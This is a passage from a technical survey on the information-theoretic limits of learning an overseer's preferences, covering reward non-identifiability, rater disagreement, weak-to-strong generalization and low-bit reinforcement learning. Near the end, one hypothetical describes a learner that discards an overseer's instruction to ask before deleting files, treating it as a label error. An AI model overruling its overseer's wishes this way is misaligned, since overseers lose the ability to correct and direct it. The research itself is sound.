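- The person gets a reward for doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a penalty for doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The proof is short. A program that describes any fitting pair of planner and reward function can run the planner on the reward function to produce the behaviour. A few more lines turn that behaviour into one of the absurd pairs, so that absurd pair is never much more complex than the simplest fitting pair.

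A separate argument concerns the sensible pair of planner and reward function, in which the planner matches human judgments about what is rational. If the reward function's sign is reversed and the planner reverses it back, the behaviour is the same. The reversed pair describes someone who wants the opposite of everything they seem to want and fails at all of it, yet its program is about as long as the original's.

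Armstrong and Mindermann also believe, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that the pair has to specify the size of every bias, and that judgments of what counts as rational vary between cultures and when the same person faces the same question twice. Critics reply that this argument is incomplete, because the laws of physics are complex too and simplicity still helps scientists find them. The argument depends on how much longer the sensible pair is than the shortest program that generates the behaviour, which nobody has measured.

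This objection seems right, but it does not affect the reversed pair, which stays close to the sensible one in length however complex both are. A small difference in length could still matter. A simplicity prior usually halves a theory's probability for each extra bit, so a ten-bit difference would favour the shorter pair by about 1,000 to 1. But simplicity does not guarantee that the shorter pair would be the right one.

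Critics also point out that physics has rival theories with identical predictions. Armstrong answers in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* that choosing between them makes no practical difference, because either can be used to make the predictions. But two accounts of a person's preferences can predict the same behaviour and still imply opposite actions for an assistant.

People can infer one another's preferences, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share beliefs, which observation alone does not supply, about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these beliefs *normative assumptions*. Training on labels already uses one such assumption, that approval usually indicates what the overseer wants. This rules out the reversed pair but does not settle the reviewer's case. A developer could explain the interaction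 to the reviewer and see whether the approvals stop, but that would help only on the further assumption that informed judgments reflect the reviewer's wishes better than uninformed ones.

### Raters who disagree

The Bradley–Terry calculation also assumes that all the choices come from one set of utilities. When many people are choosing, a 62% majority for x over y could mean that everyone slightly prefers x, that 62% strongly prefer x and 38% strongly prefer y, or that the minority cares far more than the majority.

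In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much this ambiguity can reduce average utility. They assume that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each option and makes Bradley–Terry choices based on those utilities. The *distortion* of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves with unlimited data.

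Their lower bound comes from a population in which every comparison is a tie. Suppose β is 4.60, so that a user picks an option with utility 0 over one with utility 1 only 1% of the time. About 19% of users give option A a utility of 1 and every other option 0. The remaining 81% give A a utility of 0 and every other option 0.1. The minority almost always chooses A and the majority chooses it 39% of the time, so A wins exactly half its comparisons overall, as does every other option.

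Option A has an average utility of 0.19, and each other option has 0.08. But the users' comparisons would look the same if a different option had the higher average, or if nobody cared about any of the options. With many options, a learner that sees one comparison per user will almost certainly fail to choose A and get less than half the average utility it could have.

The loss occurs because the choice probability in the Bradley–Terry formula rises more and more slowly as the utility difference grows. One intense preference therefore moves the totals less than several mild preferences that add up to the same amount. If the probability rose linearly, averaging the choices would recover average utility.

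For every method that sees one comparison per user, Gölz and colleagues prove that

distortion ≥ (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

when the number of options is large. At β = 4.60 this is about 2.34. More reliable users make the bound worse, because their choices say less about intensity.

*Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF) achieves this bound. It searches for a policy that no permitted alternative would beat in head-to-head votes. The guarantee still holds when training must keep the model close to its original behaviour, as is usually the case.

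The standard method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), fits a single reward function to everyone's comparisons and then trains the model to maximise it. If the model can move any distance from its original behaviour, the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of the bound above, or 5.5 at β = 4.60. If the model has to stay close to that behaviour, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. It has no limit if the developer can choose which pairs of options appear together.

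A second example, adapted from their proof, shows how RLHF can choose the worse of two options. With β again at 4.60, suppose 96% of users give options A, B and C utilities of 0.2, 0 and 1, and the other 4% give them 0, 1 and 0. Nearly all the comparisons involve C. A beats C 4.4% of the time and B beats C 4.9% of the time, so the fitted reward function ranks B above A. If the original model almost never produces C, training can in effect only choose between A and B, and RLHF chooses B, although its average utility is 0.04 and A's is 0.19. NLHF would choose A, because A would beat B 69% of the time in a direct vote.

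These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues do not estimate how often real populations resemble them. Recording who gave each answer can also help. In the first example, if each user compares A with two other options and makes the two choices independently, about 31% of users would choose A both times, compared with 25% for any other option tested against two ordinary ones. A learner could use this pattern to find A, but neither RLHF nor NLHF does, and the same lower bound applies to both however many comparisons each user makes.

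### Features the learner cannot see

A learner may also lack a concept that the overseer's values depend on. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) study this in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, for rewards that are weighted sums of features. The overseer demonstrates good behaviour, and the learner matches the demonstrated totals of the features it can see.

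Let w be the list of true weights, scaled to have length 1, and let the matrix A describe what the learner sees, so that features φ look to it like Aφ. A change v in the features is invisible to the learner if Av = 0. The *teaching risk* is the largest effect that an invisible change of length 1 can have on the true reward:

ρ = max w·v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

Suppose an assistant books trips, and the user gives weights of 2 to saving time, 1 to saving money and 2 to privacy. Dividing these by their length, √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, gives scaled weights of 2/3, 1/3 and 2/3. If the assistant can see time and money but not privacy, the teaching risk is the scaled weight on privacy, 2/3. The assistant could match the user's demonstrations exactly on time and money but score three points lower on privacy, which would lose 3 × 2/3 = 2 points of true reward. More demonstrations would not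 help, because the assistant could not see privacy in those either.

In general, if the learner matches the overseer on everything it can see, its true performance differs from the overseer's by at most ρ times the distance between their feature totals. Imperfect matching adds a term to this bound.

The best behaviour may not be the best one to demonstrate. Haug and colleagues describe a corridor of five cells whose rewards rise from left to right, and a learner that can recognise only the middle cell. If the overseer heads for the right-hand end, the learner may match what it sees by heading for the left-hand end, which is the worst possible behaviour. The overseer can limit the damage by moving back and forth between the middle cell and its right-hand neighbour. At worst, the learner then moves back and forth between the middle cell and its left-hand neighbour.

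Teaching the missing feature first removes the problem. Once the trip assistant can observe privacy, its teaching risk is zero, and it can match the user's performance by copying demonstrations. If it starts by observing only time, the risk is √(1/9 + 4/9) ≈ 0.75. Teaching it about money reduces the risk to 0.67, and teaching it about privacy reduces it to 0.33, so privacy should be taught first.

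Haug and colleagues tested this rule, which always teaches the feature that most reduces the teaching risk, in simulated grid worlds with 100 features. Learners did much better than when they were taught random features, and nearly as well as with a far slower method that simulated the learner's response to every feature. Performance also varied less when the teaching risk was lower. Many learners did well despite a high risk, so the bound is often pessimistic.

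The overseer has to know the true weights and what the learner cannot see. An overseer who could state the weights might teach the weighted sum as a single feature, which would bring the risk to zero in one step. Haug and colleagues exclude this by allowing only a fixed list of teachable features. Their model also leaves out the case where the overseer lacks the concept, like the reviewer who has never heard of the drug interaction. Teaching the learner more features would not improve that reviewer's demonstrations.

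### Distinctions the weaker party cannot make

Nixon (2026), in *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, derives each party's concepts from its memory limit. Both parties see the same sequence of observations. A party with m memory states treats two histories as the same if no strategy with that much memory could reveal a difference in what happens next. The stronger party therefore sorts histories into more classes than the weaker one, and each of the weaker party's classes may combine several of the stronger party's.

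The stronger party sends messages to help the weaker one act as the stronger party intends. If the two have N_s and N_w classes, the *critical rate* is

log₂ N_s − log₂ N_w bits per step.

In Nixon's main example these numbers are 781 and 289, for a critical rate of 1.43 bits. At a rate of R bits per step, the sender has 2^R possible messages. If one of the weaker party's classes combines more than 2^R of the stronger party's classes, two of them must share a message. The receiver will then sometimes confuse them, so some distortion of the intended meaning remains whatever code the parties use. Nixon's theorem gives the smallest difference in intent between two confused histories as a lower bound on this distortion, but the proof supports only that difference multiplied by the probability of confusion.

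The framework assumes error-free messages, a shared history, and a positive probability that the weaker party encounters the combined classes. Its upper bounds also assume, among other things, that successive classes are independent. The critical rate includes distinctions that make no difference to anyone's values, so it may overstate how much the parties need to communicate.

Nixon presents the critical rate as a minimum for human feedback, and predicts that the number of comparisons a developer needs will grow in proportion to the gap in capacity. But in the theorem the AI system is the sender and the human is the receiver, while feedback goes from the human to the AI system. With the overseer as sender, the formula gives no positive minimum, because a stronger learner can already make every distinction that the overseer can. The result is more relevant to how much a system would have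 to explain before a person could follow its intentions.

The experiments partly support a threshold. In a small problem about finding which of two doors hides a tiger, distortion stays above 0.3 when the rate is less than the critical 1.05 bits, and falls under 0.02 at 3 bits. In RockSample, a standard benchmark in which a robot examines rocks, distortion falls only from above 0.73 to 0.52 as the rate passes the threshold.

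Another test gives less support. Nixon tightened the permitted distortion as the task grew from two steps to five, and found that the parties needed 5, 8, 10 and 12 bits per step, against critical rates of 0.43, 0.79, 1.43 and 2.29. With five possible observations at each step, there are 31, 156, 781 and 3,906 possible histories, and numbering them all takes exactly as many bits as the parties needed. The code therefore used as many bits as sending the entire history, and saved nothing by using what the receiver already knew.

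The critical rate also depends on how the parties behave. In the main example, it falls from 1.43 bits to 0.29 after accounting for how often each class occurs when the parties act randomly, and to 0.08 when they act nearly optimally. Nobody knows how to count the classes for a person or a large language model, so the framework does not yet give a figure for any real overseer.

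## How a learner can outperform the overseer that labels its data

A learner that trains only on a weaker teacher's labels can make fewer mistakes than the teacher. Researchers call this *weak-to-strong generalization*. At first it seems to violate the data-processing inequality, because the labels contain no more information about the right answers than the teacher has.

The inequality does limit the labels, but the learner also has its prior. If Y is the right rule, F the labels and K what the learner knew before it saw them, the total information about Y is

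I(Y;F,K) = I(Y;K) + I(Y;F|K).

The overseer's knowledge limits only the second term. Suppose a language model has learned in pretraining to sort film reviews into two groups by sentiment, with 95% accuracy, but has no information about which group the overseer calls positive. The overseer then has to supply one bit. If 51 labels are each wrong 30% of the time, independently, the majority identifies the right group with probability above 99.8%. The learner then classifies reviews with 95% accuracy, although its labels were only 70% accurate. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses cases like this, in which weak labels elicit features that the stronger model acquired in pretraining.

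A learner can outperform its teacher without pretraining, because the teacher's labels can contain more information than its error rate suggests. As with random label noise, labels that are individually unreliable can jointly identify the right rule. The learner only needs a prior that favours the right kind of rule over the teacher's mistakes.

### The first experiments

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used weak models as stand-ins for people who supervise systems more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. As a ceiling, they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels. Their measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*:

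PGR = (learner − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the learner scores 70%, the PGR is 50%.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. Learners outperformed their teachers in virtually every combination, but by very different amounts. On 22 language benchmarks, the PGR was above 20% even with very weak teachers, and often above 50% for the largest learners. On chess puzzles, it was close to zero with the smallest teachers and could exceed 40% when teacher and learner were similar in size. On the third task, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, it was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%.

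Two simple changes each helped on some tasks but not on others. An extra training term that rewarded the learner for confident predictions, even when they contradicted the label, raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and largest learner. On chess, results improved when the training went through models of intermediate size, each teaching the next.

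These learners were pretrained on a great deal of human writing, so they may already have seen good answers to similar questions. Burns and colleagues avoided this problem in an image experiment by using a learner pretrained without labels. The teacher, an older network called AlexNet, was right 56.6% of the time. The learner reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones, a PGR of about 42%.

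### Experiments in 2026

Newer methods recover much more of the gap, but some of them also use more information than the weak labels contain. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from the teacher's internal activations whether each of its labels is correct. The learner then trained only on the labels with the highest scores. These are average accuracies on five sets of multiple-choice questions:

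| | OLMo2-1B teaching OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-0.6B teaching Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 43.1% | 52.6% |
| Learner before this training | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Learner with randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Learner with trusted weak labels | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Learner with correct labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

The larger OLMo model was far better than its teacher before it was trained on any labels, and by the earlier measure it would already have had a PGR of 81%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure progress from the learner's performance before training on the labels. By this measure, random weak labels recovered 12% of the possible improvement for this model and trusted ones recovered 96%. On competition mathematics, labels from a teacher that solved only 4% of the test problems raised a learner's score from 18.9% to 26.6%, while correct labels raised it to 27.4%.

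The trust network learned from correct labels on other benchmarks. These labels provided information about when the teacher is right without revealing the answers to the new questions. The network transferred well to new questions in the same format and less well to new formats. To use the method on human overseers, a developer would need cases with known answers that are hard enough to bring out the mistakes the overseers make.

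In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the learner had four billion, and the task was again to predict preferences between chat answers. Two researchers spent a week tuning existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days.

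Several of the agents' methods use the learner's prior explicitly. One of them, with a PGR of 0.93, begins like the film-review example. It searches the strong model's activations, without labels, for a direction that separates good answers from bad ones, then uses the majority of the weak labels to decide which end is good. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, uses Bayes' rule to make new labels by combining a prior from the untrained strong model's preferences with an estimate of how often the teacher errs on each kind of case. Where the teacher looks unreliable, the new label depends mostly on the prior.

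Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried the Bayesian method on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training, accuracy rose by half a percentage point, which is within the noise. They found that the strong model's own preferences were too weak to correct the labels, and suspect that a better way of eliciting them would have helped. The agents could also submit unlimited sets of predictions for scoring against correct answers, so an overseer without correct answers could use a method found this way but could not repeat the search.

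### Mistakes that do not fit the learner's categories

A weak teacher's mistakes are systematic, but a learner can still correct some of them if it groups cases differently from the teacher. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, demonstrate this with a crude teacher. It labels a film review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and otherwise gives no label.

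A learner that only weighs individual words can put all its weight on these two words. It then reproduces every label but has no basis for classifying reviews that contain neither word. Lang and colleagues' learner instead fits a linear rule to a pretrained model's representation of the whole text, in which reviews with similar meanings lie close together. Suppose a positive review praises a film about a "horrible" crime. The teacher labels it negative, but many nearby reviews are positive and correctly labelled. To copy the mistake, the learner would have to get some of those reviews wrong too.

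The theory defines a case's neighbours, for example, as its paraphrases, and makes two assumptions. One is that the learner usually gives neighbours the same answer. The other, called *expansion*, is that the mislabelled cases have enough correctly labelled neighbours. Take a group of correctly labelled cases on which some candidate rule is right. If the group is a large enough share p of all the correctly labelled cases, its neighbours must include at least a share c × p of the mislabelled ones. With c = 0.85, a learner that is right on 95% of the correctly labelled cases, and always gives neighbours the same answer, is also right on at least 81% of the mislabelled cases. For such a learner, if α is the teacher's error rate,

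learner's error ≤ disagreement with the teacher + α(1 − 3c/2).

Without expansion, the last term would be α. The theorem applies separately to positive and negative reviews, and the experiment had different results for the two. The learner's figures are the worst of five runs:

| Reviews | Measured c | Teacher's error | Learner's error on labelled reviews | Learner's error on reviews the teacher skipped |
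|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% | 29% |

The learner corrected most of the mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones. This matches a tighter version of the bound, which gave limits of 5% and 37%, respectively. The learner also did much better than chance on reviews without labels, and Lang and colleagues prove a similar bound for those. They had to measure c by a partial search for badly connected groups, so its true values may be lower. The measurement also needs correct labels, so it is more useful for explaining a success than for predicting one.

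### What disagreement reveals

A developer can observe how far a learner departs from its teacher without knowing who is right. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under some conditions this disagreement measures the improvement. Predictions are numbers, and both error and disagreement are average squared differences. Then

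learner's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement.

If the teacher's error is 0.1 and the disagreement is 0.09, the learner's error is at most 0.01.

The proof treats every predictor as a point in space. The learner picks the point closest to the teacher from the set of predictors it can represent. This set must contain the truth and be *convex*, meaning that any weighted average of two predictors in the set is also in it. Linear rules on a fixed representation form a convex set. In the triangle formed by teacher, learner and truth, the angle at the learner is at least 90 degrees, because otherwise a small step towards the truth would bring the learner closer to the teacher. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from teacher to truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which is the inequality above.

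The set has to contain the truth but not the teacher's mistakes. If the learner can represent the teacher's predictions exactly, the disagreement is zero and the theorem does not guarantee any gain. If the learner cannot represent the truth, it may disagree with the teacher because of its own limitations. For example, a learner that can only answer zero disagrees with every useful teacher but improves on none of them. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem, with extra error terms, for a learner that can only approximate the truth and sees a finite number of labels. In their experiments, the gain was close to the disagreement.

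Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy loss instead of squared loss. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy. They also relax the convexity condition, which large neural networks rarely satisfy, by using a weighted average of k strong models as the learner. This adds an error term to the bound that shrinks to zero as k grows.

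### The quadratic limit

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) examines how much a learner can gain just from being larger than its teacher. Each network computes a fixed set of random features and learns only how to weight them. The teacher has few features but fits the true labels as well as those features allow, so all its error comes from its limited size. The learner has far more features, starts with every weight at zero, and trains on unlimited labels from the teacher.

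This learner can represent everything the teacher predicts, so if it trains to the end, it reproduces the teacher exactly, including the mistakes. But it learns some components of the teacher's predictions faster than others. After training time t, it has copied a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of a component, where λ is larger for components that are more prominent in the learner's features. *Early stopping* ends training after the learner has picked up the fast components but before it has picked up the slow ones. If the truth consists of fast components and the mistakes consist mostly of slow ones, this keeps the truth and leaves out most of the mistakes.

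Suppose a teacher is the best fit its features allow and has an error of 0.1, on a scale where always answering zero has an error of 1. Its predictions then equal 0.9 times the truth plus stray components with a mean square of 0.09. The missing tenth of the truth contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to the error, and the stray components contribute the other 0.09. A learner that removes the stray components therefore has an error of 0.01, the square of the teacher's. In general, the predictions of a best-fit teacher with error L contain 1 − L times the truth, and removing the stray components leaves an error of L².

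The next table follows this learner through training, assuming λ is 1 for the truth and 0.01 for the stray components:

| Training time | Share of the true part copied | Share of the stray part copied | Learner's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1% | 0.19 |
| 7 | 99.9% | 7% | 0.011 |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 0.046 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 0.10 |

Medvedev and colleagues prove that certain linear networks achieve this quadratic improvement, up to constant and logarithmic factors. For networks with ReLU units, a standard nonlinear type, they show only that the learner's error falls roughly as L^1.49, under an unproved but well-tested assumption about random features. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) improve this to an error proportional to L² for truths made of a single kind of wave-like pattern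 on a sphere. Their formulas rest on a similar assumption and match simulations closely.

No stopping time can do much better. Medvedev and colleagues' lower bound covers any learner that could not fit its teacher better by shrinking all its predictions towards zero. This includes every learner that fits weights on fixed features by gradient descent from zero, whenever it stops. The condition places the learner inside a ball whose diameter runs from the zero predictor to the teacher. The squared distance from the truth to that ball gives

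learner's error ≥ (√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))² / 4 ≥ ¾L².

This is slightly below L² because it allows the learner any features, including ones that pretraining has fitted to the task. In Oliveira and Paquette's setting the bound is exactly L². Medvedev and colleagues also consider chains in which each learner teaches the next, as in the chess experiment. The condition can fail between the first teacher and the last learner, so the limit for chains is weaker:

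| Teacher's error | Squared | Lower bound for one learner | Lower bound for a chain of learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0092 | 0.0026 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.086 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.47 |

A teacher that is barely better than nothing therefore cannot produce a good learner in this way, even through a long chain.

Many targets do not allow the full quadratic gain, because their components need different stopping times. In an example from Oliveira and Paquette, the target is mostly a simple pattern with a faint trace of a more complex one, and the teacher is large enough to learn both. By the time the learner has picked up the complex pattern, it has also copied some of the teacher's mistakes about the simple one. At the best stopping time, the learner's error is proportional to L^(5/3). For a teacher error of 0.001, and ignoring constants, that is ten times the quadratic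 limit.

### Whether the limit concerns information

In the worked example, the trained learner predicts 0.9 times the truth, so multiplying its predictions by 1/0.9 would remove the remaining error. A developer who knows the scale of the truth could find this factor without any correct labels, because the mean square of a best-fit teacher's predictions is 1 − L, here 0.9. The labels and the learner's prior together contain enough information for a perfect answer, and the limit of 0.01 arises because the training method never scales the predictions up.

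Rescaling helps only after the learner has removed the stray components. Rescaling the teacher directly would enlarge those components too and raise the error from 0.1 to 0.11. The learner can remove them because its prior favours the fast components, which happen to contain the truth. If the truth were slow and the mistakes fast, early stopping would keep the mistakes instead.

Medvedev and colleagues say their limit does not apply to a learner that starts from a pretrained predictor instead of zero. If the pretrained predictor is better than the teacher, the learner can outperform the teacher by any amount. Developers usually fine-tune large language models from pretrained weights, so the theorem does not cap the gains in the experiments above.

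The limit also assumes that the teacher is a best fit to the truth. A teacher that learned from noisy data may instead predict the full truth plus noise, in which case a learner that filters out the noise has no missing tenth to restore. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) analyses teachers whose error includes such a noise term and finds that a learner's error can shrink at the best possible rate even when the noise term does not shrink.

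For yes-or-no questions the limit matters less, because only the sign of a prediction counts. Take a best-fit teacher with an error of 0.9, whose predictions contain a tenth of the truth. A learner that keeps only that tenth has a squared error of 0.81, but every sign is right. Wu and Sahai (2025) studied classification with teachers whose labels become almost random as the problem grows. According to Oliveira and Paquette, Wu and Sahai found that the learner also ends up guessing under some conditions but generalises perfectly under others. Perfect generalisation is possible because nearly random labels still carry some information.

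The labels carry little information about any part of the truth that the teacher cannot represent. In another of Oliveira and Paquette's examples, the complex component exceeds the teacher's capacity, so almost none of it appears in the labels. The learner can then improve on the teacher by at most a constant factor, no matter when training stops. It could do better only if its prior already contained the missing component.

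### When the learner copies the mistakes

The gain disappears when the teacher's mistakes are as easy to learn as the truth. Burns and colleagues tested this with linear rules on a language model's representation of science questions. When the teacher used some of the learner's features, the learner could reproduce its predictions and hardly improved on it. When they replaced the teacher's mistakes with the same number of random ones, the learner was far more accurate than its labels. They also added random mistakes to the labels of a teacher that used 300 features. The learner recovered roughly that teacher's original accuracy, so it removed the added noise and kept the teacher's own errors.

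They also varied the pattern of mistakes while keeping the error rate the same. When the labels were wrong on the longest examples, the learner picked up those mistakes much faster than a weak model's natural ones. The accuracy of an overseer's labels is therefore a poor predictor of how good the learner will be.

Overtraining causes a similar problem in large language models. When the gap between teacher and learner was large, accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. On the language benchmarks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points over training to the end. Finding that moment requires correct labels, and stopping when the learner best matched held-out weak labels instead gave a PGR about 10 points lower. The confidence term reduced the problem by making the learner less likely to copy the teacher's mistakes.

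Like early stopping, having too few labels can keep a learner from fully copying its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies learners that have the same capacity as the teacher and train to convergence, but on too few labels to reproduce it exactly. In this setting, more labels from the same teacher can make copying easier.

Larger learners copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did, which is encouraging, but Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for human overseers. A future model will probably have learned a lot about how people judge things, including where they go wrong, so human mistakes may be easy for it to imitate. For example, a model that has learned pharmacology could correct a reviewer who does not know that two drugs interact, but it can also identify which prescriptions the reviewer gets wrong,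 which makes the mistake a simple pattern to copy.

All of these experiments have correct answers to score against. When the labels express an overseer's values, a label that conflicts with the learner's prior may be a mistake or an unusual wish. Suppose an overseer wants an assistant to ask before deleting even temporary files, and the learner's prior is that nobody wants this. A method that lets the learner overrule doubtful labels could discard the instruction as an error, and the learner's disagreement with the overseer would look like an improvement. Charikar and colleagues' theorem would not apply, because it requires that the learner can represent the truth and fits the labels as closely as it can. The overseer could settle the matter by thinking more about a few of the disputed cases, which would add information missing from both the original labels and the prior.

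## How much behaviour a few bits of feedback can change

A few bits from the overseer may greatly change the behaviour of a learner with a strong prior. Observing n more bits of information can allow a system to perform more than n additional bits of optimization, contrary to a conjecture by the AI researcher John Wentworth.

Wentworth defines optimization by analogy with channel capacity. A system receives a random goal and chooses an action, and the action and the environment together produce an outcome. The system's optimization is the largest mutual information it can create between the goal and the outcome, which is how much an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome alone.

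In one environment that fits the conjecture, a fair coin sets a single hidden bit and the system chooses a one-bit action. The outcome is the exclusive-or of the two bits, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. A system that cannot see the hidden bit has no influence, because the outcome is 50–50 whatever it does, but a system that sees the bit can choose the outcome. Observing one bit therefore adds one bit of optimization.

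In the counterexample, a random 50-bit password guards a channel that can carry a million bits. The system's action is a message and a guess at the password. The outcome is the message if the guess is right, and zero otherwise. Without the password, a guess succeeds once in 2^50 tries, so the system gets about a billionth of a bit through on average. With the password, it gets a million bits through, so observing 50 bits adds a million bits of optimization.

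People who discussed the result disagreed about how typical such locks are. One objection was that if most of the world worked this way, short formulas would have enormous effects, like magic. A reply was that a little knowledge often does have enormous effects. For example, Maxwell's equations make electronics possible, and knowing the right catalyst for the Haber process lets chemists produce huge amounts of fertiliser. But these are facts about laws, which summarise many experiments, and a chemist still has to know what is in each tank.

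A pretrained language model has already absorbed many such regularities. Another participant remarked that a raw model is a poor assistant but needs little steering to become a good one, because it already produces a good assistant's behaviour with a small but not negligible probability. If that probability is one in 1,000, selecting that behaviour takes about 10 bits.

However, the system did not learn its goal from the password. An overseer who sends 50 bits still conveys at most 50 bits about what they want. Those bits can select one of 2^50 behaviours, each as elaborate as the learner can make it.

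### Rewards and demonstrations

A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) contrasts this with pretraining, where the model learns from every token. In reinforcement learning, a model may write hundreds of thousands of tokens before it receives one score. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the training signal in pretraining at about 3 bits per token. At that rate, a model gets about 30,000 bits from a 10,000-token demonstration, but at most one bit from a right-or-wrong score on its own answer of the same length.

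Most of the bits in a demonstration concern wording and other details that don't matter to the task, and nothing in it marks which bits do matter. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* argues that a model learning from demonstrations therefore has to store the irrelevant details along with the useful ones. A model learning from scores can separate them, because over many samples the features that earn a reward keep recurring in the rewarded answers, while the other differences between answers cancel out. If this is right, reinforcement learning should work with much smaller changes to the model than learning from demonstrations does.

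The paper tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters, using the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Its method, TinyLoRA, freezes the model's weights and trains a few numbers that control adjustments along directions already prominent in them. Thirteen numbers of 16 bits each make an update of 208 bits.

| Trained parameters | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Accuracy after learning from demonstrations |
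|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Demonstrations worked best with updates of at least a million parameters. The reinforcement learning runs scored four answers to each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes, giving 90,000 scores that carried at most 90,000 bits. The smallest update in the table could store at most 208 of those bits.

In a second experiment, the same model trained on harder problems. Its average score on six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trainable parameters, to 53.2% with 196, and to 55.2% when all the parameters could change.

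Like the 545-byte program that adapted OLMo3-32B to GSM8K, an update this small probably brought out knowledge the model already had. The paper suggests that training changed the style of the answers, for instance by making them longer. In the second experiment, the untrained model already scored 88.2% on GSM8K, so part of the rise from 76% may come from how the model presented its answers. Qwen's pretraining data may also have included similar problems, and Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters to match Qwen models. Within the Qwen family, larger models needed fewer trained parameters than smaller ones to get close to their best performance. All the tests were in mathematics, so the results may not apply to other subjects.

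A small update also limits overfitting. There are only 2^208 possible updates of 208 bits. By a standard argument that covers all of them at once, the chosen update's accuracy on 7,500 training problems exceeds its accuracy on new problems by at most

√((208 ln 2 + ln 20) / (2 × 7,500)) ≈ 10 percentage points,

with 95% probability. This assumes that the starting model had not already seen the training problems. The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) uses TinyLoRA to obtain guarantees of this kind. Because scores are too sparse to train a tiny update well, its method first trains a teacher without a limit on size and then has a small student imitate the teacher token by token. Only the student's few kilobytes count in the bound.

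### What an update stores

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured the difference between the two kinds of training in bits. They used both to train the same adapter, a small set of trainable weights (here 2.2 million) added to a frozen model, on 2,000 three-digit additions. Accuracy rose from 77% to about 94% either way.

The researchers measured what an adapter had stored about its training examples by comparing how compactly it could encode those answers and unseen ones. They then subtracted the same difference for adapters trained on other sums. By this measure, an adapter stored about 193 bits when it learned from demonstrations and about 57 when it learned through reinforcement learning. Both figures are tiny compared with the adapter's capacity. Most of the researchers' adapters could hold 2 or more bits per parameter, which would put this one's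 capacity at over four million bits.

They also planted secrets among the training examples, such as a user's random code, which the model could answer only from memory. The demonstrations stated the secrets outright, and the adapter trained on them stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes and 60% in eight-digit ones. The adapter trained with reinforcement learning stored none. For a two-digit code that appeared 64 times, at most ten of the model's 1,536 sampled answers were right. It never guessed an eight-digit code correctly.

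A score carries little information when success is unlikely. If the learner has one chance in 90 million of guessing a code, each score carries about 0.0000003 bits on average. Scores can therefore reinforce a behaviour that the learner already tries now and then, but they are nearly useless for conveying an unusual wish that it would never act on by chance. An overseer can convey that wish far more efficiently by stating it.

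One bit of feedback can reinforce a great deal when the model has produced the answer itself, because the rewarded sample contains the whole answer. Tan and colleagues use this to explain why the model stored any information about the additions during reinforcement learning. The 57 bits stored are far below the limit of one bit per score, since the model received 48,000 scores.

### Choosing the best of n answers

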